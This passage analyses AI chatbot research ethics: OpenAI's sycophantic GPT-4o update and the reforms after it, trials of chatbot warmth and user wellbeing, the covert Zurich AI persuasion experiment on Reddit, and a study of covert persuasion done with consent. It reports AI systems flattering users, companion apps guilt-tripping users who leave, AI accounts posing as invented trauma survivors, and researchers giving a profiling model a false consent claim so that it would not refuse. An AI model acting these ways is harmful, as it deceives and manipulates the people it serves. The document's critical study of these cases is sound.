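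The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get harmful help. They also covered high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. A chatbot that tells an ordinary user their bad idea is brilliant would pass most of these tests. OpenAI also checked for severe risks such as cyberattacks, but those checks were for its most advanced models and would not have tested for flattery.

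The last check was the A/B test, which compared versions on users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used ChatGPT. Users preferred the new version, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries they were also more likely to come back every day. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up. High ratings showed that the training had worked, but couldn't reveal a problem with the ratings themselves. Ratings of single replies also miss any harm that takes a week to appear.

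The update's numbers were good, but testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because of the "positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision. Willison considers overruling the testers the biggest mistake. Without a sycophancy test, however, the testers had only an impression to set against the data.

In its account, OpenAI does not mention asking the people in the A/B test for consent or having anyone outside the company review the release. OpenAI also told users little when it released the update to everyone. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", but the company later admitted that its release notes had too little information.

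### Which promises OpenAI kept

After the rollback, OpenAI promised six reforms:

- treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good
- add an opt-in "alpha" test for some releases
- give hands-on testing more weight
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- measure more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
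- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

In its first post, OpenAI had also promised a choice of personalities, more weight on long-term satisfaction and ways for the public to influence ChatGPT's default behaviour.

OpenAI has improved its testing. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the new model's safety tests, gives a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main version of GPT-5 and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader produced the test scores, they may overstate the improvement, because the model would have learned to score well with that grader.

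According to OpenAI's report on GPT-5.1, the company introduced a test in October 2025 for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and has since made the test part of its standard checks before release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* describes an update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced undesirable replies to people in distress by 65–80%. Later versions of the test use long simulated conversations, which is an improvement because dependence is unlikely to show in a single reply.

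The promise to block launches is harder to assess. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update to ChatGPT, compares the new model for Plus and Pro subscribers with the one it replaced. The table shows how often each model's replies broke OpenAI's rules in simulated conversations designed to be difficult.

| Subject | June 2026 model | August 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.9% | 1.9% |
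| Emotional reliance | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% |

All three rates rose, but only the rise for self-harm was statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway because tests with real users had not found an increase in undesirable replies. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to results from live users than to a warning from another check. This decision is easier to defend, though, because OpenAI had looked for the harmful replies themselves instead of asking whether users liked the model, and it published the warning. The report does not specify what score would stop a release, and it has no section on sycophancy, though OpenAI may still test for it internally. A month later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that OpenAI's next major model did better than the August model on all three subjects.

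Publishing such a detailed report on an update to existing models largely keeps OpenAI's promise about communication. OpenAI also kept its promise to offer a choice of personalities. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about the Model Spec and made some changes to it as a result. The survey was a modest form of democratic input, but it concerned general rules, so the public still had no say over any particular release.

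There is less evidence of the opt-in alpha test. The reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 cite A/B tests and "online experimentation" without mentioning volunteers. This is a pity, because the alpha test was the only reform under which OpenAI would have asked users to agree before trying an unfinished model. OpenAI also set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, but describes the council's role as advisory, unlike that of an IRB.

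It is also unclear whether OpenAI now gives more weight to long-term satisfaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was one of the measures on which the faulty update had done well.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) also reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty, care and "human agency", which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new passage covers how models should use memories and other context, which is relevant given OpenAI's suspicions about memory in 2025. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates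 Its Model Spec* (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. The old text discouraged sycophancy but did not prevent the April 2025 update, so the release tests probably matter more than the wording.

### How other laboratories test for sycophancy

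OpenAI could have had a sycophancy test much earlier. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, developed one in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some experts were astounded that OpenAI had nothing similar three years later. Their article does not describe how Anthropic used the test when deciding on releases, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic would have stopped a similar update. The experiment by Williams and colleagues also gives reason not to expect too much of standard sycophancy tests.

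Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta have since built a more careful test. It labels each claim first, for example as valid, invalid or contested, and counts agreement as a fault only if the claim called for correction or qualification. A simple count of agreement would penalise a chatbot for agreeing with someone who is right. The automated grader matched the majority view of three human judges on 92% of 299 replies. The test contains 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement, and the code is public, so other companies could use it before a release. However, it scores only one reply per message, so it would miss the gradual build-up of dependence that OpenAI's simulated conversations are meant to detect. Both companies' tests grade what the chatbot writes, so a model could pass them and still leave its users feeling worse.

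## Controlled trials of chatbot warmth and users' wellbeing

Several research teams have tested how chatbots affect users' feelings. The most precise study is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, which Hannah Rose Kirk, Henry Davidson and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute released in December 2025. They made one chatbot friendlier or more distant in measured steps, randomly assigned users to the different versions and followed them for a month.

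### How the researchers adjusted the chatbot

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer. If the activations are h and the vector is v, the model continues with h + λv instead of h. The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the strength of the steering, and a negative λ reverses its direction.

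To find a vector for relationship-seeking, Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one warm, personal reply and one formal, detached reply. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the model, Meta's Llama 3.1, more likely to produce the warm replies and subtracting it made the detached ones more likely. The trial used five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model behaves as usual at 0, while at 1 it jokes, claims feelings and experiences, and shows a personal interest in the user.

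Users can talk a chatbot out of a written instruction to be friendly, although such an instruction would have been simpler than steering. When simulated users asked for a different manner, such as that of a close friend, the steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while the scores of models that relied on written instructions moved by about four points. Shifts that large would have blurred the differences between the groups in a month-long trial.

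The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, so any effect of the warm versions may come partly from flattery.

The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and 1,996 of them began the conversations. Participants talked to their assigned version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and were due to answer a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the month-long and single-session studies, so comparisons between the two are weaker evidence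 than comparisons within either.

### Better mood, but no better health

Participants who discussed emotional topics rated their mood just before and after each conversation. Averaged over the month, the two warm versions left them 2.53 points happier on a 100-point scale than the two distant versions did. The benefit shrank over repeated sessions, as mood in the warm group fell by 0.12 points per session. The distant group's decline of 0.04 points per session was small enough to be due to chance. If both declines were steady, the advantage fell from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the twentieth.

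The lift in mood did not lead to better longer-term health. Before and after the month, participants answered questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact, which the researchers combined into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The difference between the warm and distant versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The researchers found no sign that the warm versions left people lonelier.

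This is good evidence against a large average effect but weaker evidence against a small one, because the interval extends to 0.05 SD, a shift that could still matter across a large population. Both groups also had a chatbot, so comparing them can't show whether talking to one is itself good or bad for people.

The topic of conversation made slightly more difference than the chatbot's warmth. People who spent the month on emotional topics finished with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who discussed policy. This gap arose because the policy group had improved by 0.09 SD, while the emotional group ended no worse than people who had a single session. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken time away from more beneficial ones. That is plausible but tentative, since it depends on the comparison without random assignment. The interval printed for the policy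 group's gain, 0.08 to 0.25, is not centred on 0.09, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two normally go together, but they can separate, as when a gambler keeps playing long after he has stopped enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same separation in chatbot users.

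After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people tired of the warm chatbot and grew fonder of the distant one. They found the two about equally helpful throughout.

Participants wanted the chatbot more as the month went on. Each Friday, they rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. The warm versions raised this "separation distress" by 6.04 points out of 100. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones, mostly because of a jump in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. A month with a warm version also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 5.83 points, while a single session had no such effect.

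The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could either finish at once or say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time but earned no extra pay. About 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session. But on average the warm versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the distant ones, so this test only partly supports the survey answers. Commercial apps may make leaving harder. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of five companion apps, all of which used emotional pressure on departing users, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?"

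At the end, participants still found the warm versions more engaging, though by a smaller margin than at first. The gap between liking and wanting is not necessarily worrying, since novelty also wears off in friendships while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues reply that a healthy friendship gives something back, whereas their participants felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and using it did not improve their health.

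The researchers also sorted participants by the direction of their trends. For 23% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. Warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 people compared with distant versions, a difference of about 4 percentage points. There was one additional case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version, compared with people who discussed policy with a distant version. "Dependency" is a strong word for this, since the main classification used only the direction of each trend, and a person who enjoyed the chatbot slightly less and was slightly sadder to see the study end would count.

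A warm chatbot appeals to people most in their first conversation with it, and the appeal then fades. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies or conversations, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update. Ratings from first conversations will overstate how much people want warmth after a month of it.

### Why moderate warmth had the strongest effects

Users' engagement, attachment, sense that the chatbot was a friend and desire for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5 and were weaker at 1, the warmest setting. The headline figures average these two settings, so they probably understate the effects of moderate warmth.

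Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. People may not accept a machine that displays too much emotion or talks about its life. The trial did not test this explanation directly. Lower coherence is unlikely to explain the drop, because people in the earlier calibration study did not find the warmest replies noticeably less coherent.

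The researchers had a language model score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 to see where commercial products fall on the steering scale. The median 2025 model matched a setting of 0.28, a little over halfway from the unsteered chatbot to 0.5, the setting with the strongest effects. Scores had been rising by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. A company that keeps whichever version its users prefer would have a reason to move closer to 0.5 but little reason to go past it.

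### The MIT and OpenAI trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had already run a trial on ChatGPT itself, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The eleven researchers, four of whom worked for OpenAI, asked people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that disrupts the rest of life.

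The assigned conditions made no significant difference, according to the revised paper of October 2025. The first version, from March, reported several differences, including that people with either voice ended up less lonely than people who typed. Those analyses adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, which is risky because the assigned condition affected use. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people who typed averaged 4.4. Adjusting for use therefore means comparing unusually keen typists with ordinary voice users, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary from March, gives the earlier findings.

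The remaining finding was that people who used the chatbot more finished the month lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. This is only a correlation, because the researchers set a minimum amount of use and participants chose how much more to talk. Daily use ranged from about 1 minute to nearly 28. Loneliness may therefore have caused heavy use instead of resulting from it. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not account for people who became lonely during the month, for example because a relationship ended in the second week.

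Daily use was also weakly correlated with loneliness. In the March analysis, one SD of extra daily use was associated with 0.03 points more loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 0.04 SD, and with about 0.14 SD more dependence. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

A companion study of everyday ChatGPT use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used software to label emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most sampled users had neutral or practical conversations, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average over all users could easily miss an effect on those few.

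The two studies show how misleading usage data can be. In the ChatGPT usage data, most emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations were more emotional. The studies counted the cues differently, but the reversal is most likely because people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

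### Following users for a year

Four weeks may be too short for dependence to develop. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up people from a five-week experiment held in 2024, in which 89 people were assigned to use an AI chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 carried on as normal. Attachment increased among the assigned users, but dependence did not in either group.

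A year later, 114 of these people answered a new survey. Those who had reported stronger motives for using AI in 2024, whether for company, escape, entertainment or practical help, had more problematic use in 2025. Emotional use, such as turning to AI to manage feelings, accounted for more of this link than how often people used AI. Suh and colleagues propose that a shift towards emotional use could serve as an early warning of problematic use.

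One problem with that proposal is that the adapted questionnaire counts turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of problematic use, so people who use AI for emotional reasons will score higher almost by definition. The survey also measured emotional use and problematic use at the same time, and nobody had measured problematic use in 2024, so it is unclear which came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. The concern is reasonable, but a correlation over time is weaker evidence than a trial.

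### Trials that found benefits

Some trials have found that chatbots help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Flourish, an app in which a chatbot asks students about their mood, discusses it with them and suggests an activity such as journaling, walking or complimenting someone. In autumn 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three US institutions to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list.

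Students with the app reported more positive affect than the waiting-list group, by 0.23 SD at week four and 0.33 SD at week six, partly because they felt calmer and partly because they avoided a decline that the waiting-list group experienced during term. They also did better on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a broad measure of flourishing. The app had no significant effect on negative affect, depression, anxiety or stress.

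These results are encouraging but not very firm. The p-values for the main improvements were between 0.02 and 0.05, which is weak evidence when a study tests more than ten outcomes. Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares. The colleagues who recruited the students and collected the data had no such ties.

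*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial that divided 147 adults into three groups. One used ChatMind, a chatbot app based on a short form of talking therapy; one used ChatGPT; and one only filled in questionnaires. After three weeks, depression scores had fallen by 0.47 SD with ChatMind and 0.44 SD with ChatGPT, relative to the questionnaire-only group. A second depression scale and the measures of anxiety and wellbeing showed no significant effects. The researchers planned the trial to detect only very large effects, so it could easily have missed a gain in wellbeing.

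De Freitas also reviews experiments on companion chatbots, some of them his own. Talking to a chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In a study by other researchers, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had first met briefly face to face.

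### Why the results differ

The trials disagree less than they seem to, because they compared different things. In the table, a minus sign for depression means fewer symptoms.

| Trial | Comparison | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or distant chatbot | Emotional health | 0.00 SD |
| Fang and colleagues | Nine ways of using ChatGPT | Loneliness, dependence | Not significant |
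| Kuta and colleagues | Therapy chatbot or ChatGPT | Depression | 0.03 SD |
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatGPT or no chatbot | Depression | −0.44 SD |
| Cachia and colleagues | Wellbeing app or waiting list | Positive affect, week six | +0.33 SD |
| Cachia and colleagues | Wellbeing app or waiting list | Depression, anxiety | Not significant |

The choice of comparison group best explains the pattern. Trials that compared one chatbot with another found little or no difference in health, while the clear benefits appeared in trials where the comparison group had no chatbot. Almost any chatbot may help a little, but a trial that gives everyone a chatbot cannot detect that benefit. Or people may report feeling better when they have been given something to do and know that others are waiting. Participants in the trial by Kuta and colleagues knew which group they were in, as do students on a waiting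 list.

The chatbot's purpose seems a natural explanation, since Flourish encourages users to do things with other people, whereas a relationship-seeking chatbot draws attention to itself. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, also rates the evidence for structured therapy chatbots as stronger than the evidence for companions. But the therapy chatbot did no better than ChatGPT in the only trial here to test purpose directly. With about 50 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest advantage.

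Results also depend on the choice of measure. Flourish increased pleasant feelings without reducing unpleasant ones, so a trial that measured only depression would have found no benefit. Kirk and colleagues found that mood improved right after conversations, but found no effect on questionnaires about the preceding weeks. Separating these explanations would require a trial that randomly assigned people to a warm chatbot, a plain one or an equally absorbing activity without a chatbot, and measured both mood and health in every group.

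### How the researchers looked after participants

Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent, and approval from an Oxford ethics committee and the UK AI Security Institute, before giving people a chatbot designed to make them attached to it. Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical faults. They received educational material each week and, at the end, an explanation of the study's purpose and advice about relationships with AI. Of those who started the conversations, 91% stayed to the final session, and 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study. Consent and monitoring evidently did not stop the researchers from detecting attachment.

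The other trials took similar precautions. An independent IRB approved the MIT and OpenAI trial, and participants explicitly agreed to the use of their conversations. OpenAI removed personal details before passing the data to MIT. The researchers watched for extreme use, found none, and listed sources of mental health support in the consent form and after every survey. Kuta and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee in Olomouc and excluded people receiving psychiatric treatment. ChatMind directed anyone who mentioned suicide or self-harm to a helpline. Suh and colleagues asked for fresh consent before linking people's new answers to their old ones.

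The analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use relied on a different safeguard, privacy. People could ignore the survey, but for the conversations, Phang and colleagues emphasise that software applied the labels and no person read the text. As with the Facebook experiment, this does not amount to consent, but OpenAI observed the conversations without altering them.

Careful recruitment also leaves out some of the people at greatest risk. All these trials studied adults, so they provide no evidence about children, and the trial by Kuta and colleagues provides none about people in psychiatric treatment.

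OpenAI and MIT published their results on 21 March 2025, about five weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model they had studied. OpenAI therefore already had questionnaires, a review board and a way to recruit volunteers. A four-week trial would have delayed the update by at least a month. Adding mood questions to the A/B test would have been quicker, but would probably have missed the kind of attachment that took weeks to develop in Kirk and colleagues' participants.

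## The University of Zurich's undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

Unlike the volunteers in the chatbot trials, members of r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, did not know they were talking to a machine. For about four months from November 2024, researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments there under invented human identities, to find out how well AI could change people's minds. They told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on 26 April.

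### What the accounts posted

The forum has almost four million users. Someone posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that shifts their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas.

Many of the AI accounts' comments described invented personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments written as a "male survivor" of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released with Reddit's permission, and checked samples by hand. About 43% of the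 comments claimed a personal identity, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience.

The researchers' unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains how they produced the comments. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the language models saw only the post. For a personalised reply, another model first used the poster's last 100 posts and comments to guess their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had already earned deltas. The software wrote 16 candidate replies for each post, and a language model chose one by knockout tournament. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

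The researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", presumably so that it would not refuse. 404 Media published the instructions in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### Changed opinions and unmeasured moods

The draft covers 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

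| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, raised the success rate by about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

The gap between AI and human comments is much larger, but the draft probably overstates it. Across all 1,783 comments, the 137 deltas amount to about 8%, roughly half the rate for the two best kinds of reply. Excluding deleted posts may explain much of that difference, and the draft doesn't make clear whether the human baseline excludes them too. The draft also can't separate the effect of an argument from the effect of a false claim to personal experience. A delta records what someone was willing to concede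 in a thread that day, and nobody checked whether they still held the new view a month later.

None of this is evidence about mood, because the researchers did not ask anyone how they felt. Jaidka and Ahmed's classifier labeled about a fifth of the comments as using emotion in place of reasoning, and the human checkers tended to count more, but emotional text does not always change its readers' feelings.

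The best-documented emotional reaction came after the moderators revealed the experiment, when members responded to the deception with what the researchers called "disappointment and frustration". No one knows whether the comments themselves had upset or comforted anyone, so the university had no measurements to support its later assurance that risks such as trauma were minimal.

### What the ethics committee advised

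In April 2024, a University of Zurich researcher submitted the plan to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. It was the only one of four proposed studies to use AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised justifying the approach better, informing participants as much as possible, and complying fully with the platform's rules.

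The researchers ignored at least the last two. They informed no participants while the experiment ran and later acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They could do this because, as the university told 404 Media, the committee's opinions are recommendations and "not legally binding". The draft nevertheless states that the committee approved the study. Similarly, Cornell decided that it had nothing to review in the Facebook experiment, but by the time that decision reached the journal, it was being described as an "approval".

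According to Notebookcheck, the moderators alleged that the committee had authorised "values-based arguments" and that the team then switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without approval. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* also reports that the team never sought approval for the change. If so, the committee never assessed the profiling.

The lead researcher left the university in September 2024 and began the experiment afterwards. The university therefore argued that the researchers were responsible, and said that none of its staff or students were working on the project while it ran. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier response to complaints. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university told the moderators that the faculty's ethics commission had investigated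 and formally warned the principal investigator. The university has not named anyone involved, so outsiders can't tell whether the principal investigator it warned was the lead researcher who had left.

The commission declined to block publication, saying it had no power to do so. It also thought suppressing the results would be disportionate, given their importance and the low risk. After the press reported the story, the university announced that the committee would adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before experiments on them. The researchers decided not to publish.

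Reddit learned of the experiment only after it ended. The company banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the team's conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and promised formal legal demands. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo in 2025 that she was concerned about user profiling but had not opened a formal investigation. She first had to establish whether the university or the individuals were responsible.

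### The researchers' defence

The researchers said that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that members of this forum ask for arguments against their own views, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They later issued a "full and deeply felt apology" for the discomfort they had caused.

The point about disclosure has some force, since people may discount an argument if they know a machine wrote it, and labelled comments would therefore have tested something else. But that is a reason only for leaving the comments unlabelled, not for failing to ask the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand. The moderators might well have refused, but that possibility didn't justify failing to ask them.

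The point about the setting is weaker, because members had invited arguments from other people, in a forum that banned AI comments. That invitation did not cover a stranger studying their posting history or falsely claiming to have been raped.

Critics also questioned whether the research was worth the deception. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, called its scientific quality "more than dubious". The bioethicist Samia Hurst's more basic objection, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), was that people who take part in a study provide a service, so researchers must inform them of even low risks.

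The moderators wanted the results withheld to discourage others from trying the same thing, whereas Michelle Meyer and her co-signers had opposed punishing Facebook for publishing. In the Zurich case, the penalty mainly hurt the researchers' careers, because copies of the draft were already circulating and the findings are public.

### People who never agreed

Even if the researchers had obtained consent from everyone whose post they answered, they would still have experimented on other people, because the comments were public. Readers rated the comments highly enough for the accounts to collect more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. A rape survivor could have read the invented survivor's story and replied with their own. Researchers can't get consent from everyone who might open a public thread, and they can't hide a comment from those who decline.

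Some of the harm also falls on people who never saw an AI comment. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, asked whether members would now trust that they were arguing with people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment* quotes the moderators making the same point: "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals."

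Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that research guidelines may need to require community consultation and disclosure of AI authorship, and to prohibit impersonation. Medicine offers a partial precedent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) cites the Zurich case alongside work on consulting community members about trials that waive individual consent. On Reddit, the moderators are the obvious people to consult because they know the forum and can refuse on its behalf. However, their permission would not amount to consent from four million users, and the story about rape would still have been false.

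### Experiments on a volunteer's own screen

A different study design avoids involving most bystanders. *Outer Limits* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that replaces the text, images and comments of chosen Reddit posts, but only on the participant's screen. The extension intercepts the participant's votes and comments and records them for the researchers instead of sending them to Reddit, though the page responds as usual.

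The feed-ranking experiments were less contained, because participants could still reply to posts in public. A participant made angrier by the reordered feed could have posted a hostile reply to someone who had never heard of the study.

To check whether the altered pages looked genuine, Mao and colleagues showed 219 people either real or altered posts and warned some of them that the content might be fake. Neither the alteration nor the warning significantly changed how odd people found the pages. The test was fairly lenient, since it could rule out only differences of 0.5 standard deviations or more, and it used just two posts from a humour forum.

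The extension would not have reproduced the Zurich experiment exactly, because volunteers know they are in a study and, in the system as described, their replies go unanswered, so there is no live debate. Mao and colleagues also accept that containment does not settle questions of deception, consent or debriefing.

OpenAI instead tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, which the moderators compared favourably with experimenting on people without consent. Using a copy doesn't affect live discussions, but it can't show whether an argument would have changed the original poster's mind. Condom-Tibau and colleagues favour open platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds and apps. Researchers could offer volunteers an altered feed there without the company's help, though anything the volunteers posted in response would still reach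 other people.

### Covert persuasion with consent

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion on people who had agreed to take part in a study. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks, ending in late September 2026. The researchers secretly instructed one version to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It had to be brief, and could argue at most once per conversation and only when the subject arose naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

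Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), compared with 0.36 SD for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of one question, these shifts corresponded to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift is not distinguishable from zero, although the 0.034 SD shift, measured on the full three-question scale, just reached significance in a one-sided test.

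The covert version had few chances to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Among users who did encounter its argument, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 SD, probably because a sentence or two in passing is much weaker than a sustained debate.

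These results don't contradict the Zurich draft. The Reddit accounts hid that an AI ran them, but they argued openly with people who had asked for an argument. The single open conversation was similar in that respect and also worked well.

Velez and colleagues obtained informed consent at the start, telling participants how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information. The paper does not list the topic or the secret instruction among these disclosures. The review boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt, and a monitoring system alerted the team to sensitive or unsafe conversations. The paper's ethics statement does not mention debriefing. Participants were therefore not fully informed, but they knew far more than the members of r/ChangeMyView did. Their conversations were also private, so no bystanders read the arguments.

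Velez and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may have made participants wary and reduced the effect. They also had to email 4.97 million voters to enrol 4,423 consenting participants, fewer than one in a thousand. Still, the study undermines the claim that research on covert AI persuasion has to use people who have not consented.

An earlier pilot on the same platform was more closely related to wellbeing. For about a week, one version of the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health whenever the topic came up, while another gave a balanced account. The first version shifted opinions by 0.17 SD. Three weeks after the pilot, the difference was 0.10 SD, and by nine weeks it was no longer significant. The chatbot was instructed to drop the argument if a user showed any sign of distress. Any company testing a persuasive or emotional chatbot could easily take the same precaution.

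Both experiments measured opinions, and the small effects they found from covert influence may not carry over to mood. A hidden political goal can shape a chatbot's replies only when a relevant topic comes up, while a change in warmth, like the one Kirk and colleagues tested, can affect every reply.

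## United States research rules and the DETOUR Act

Velez and colleagues submitted their study of covert AI persuasion to review boards at Yale and Columbia. If a company secretly gave its own chatbot the same instructions, US research law would not normally require it to ask a board. This gap comes from the scope of the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects. Since 2019, a group of senators has proposed closing part of the gap with the DETOUR Act.

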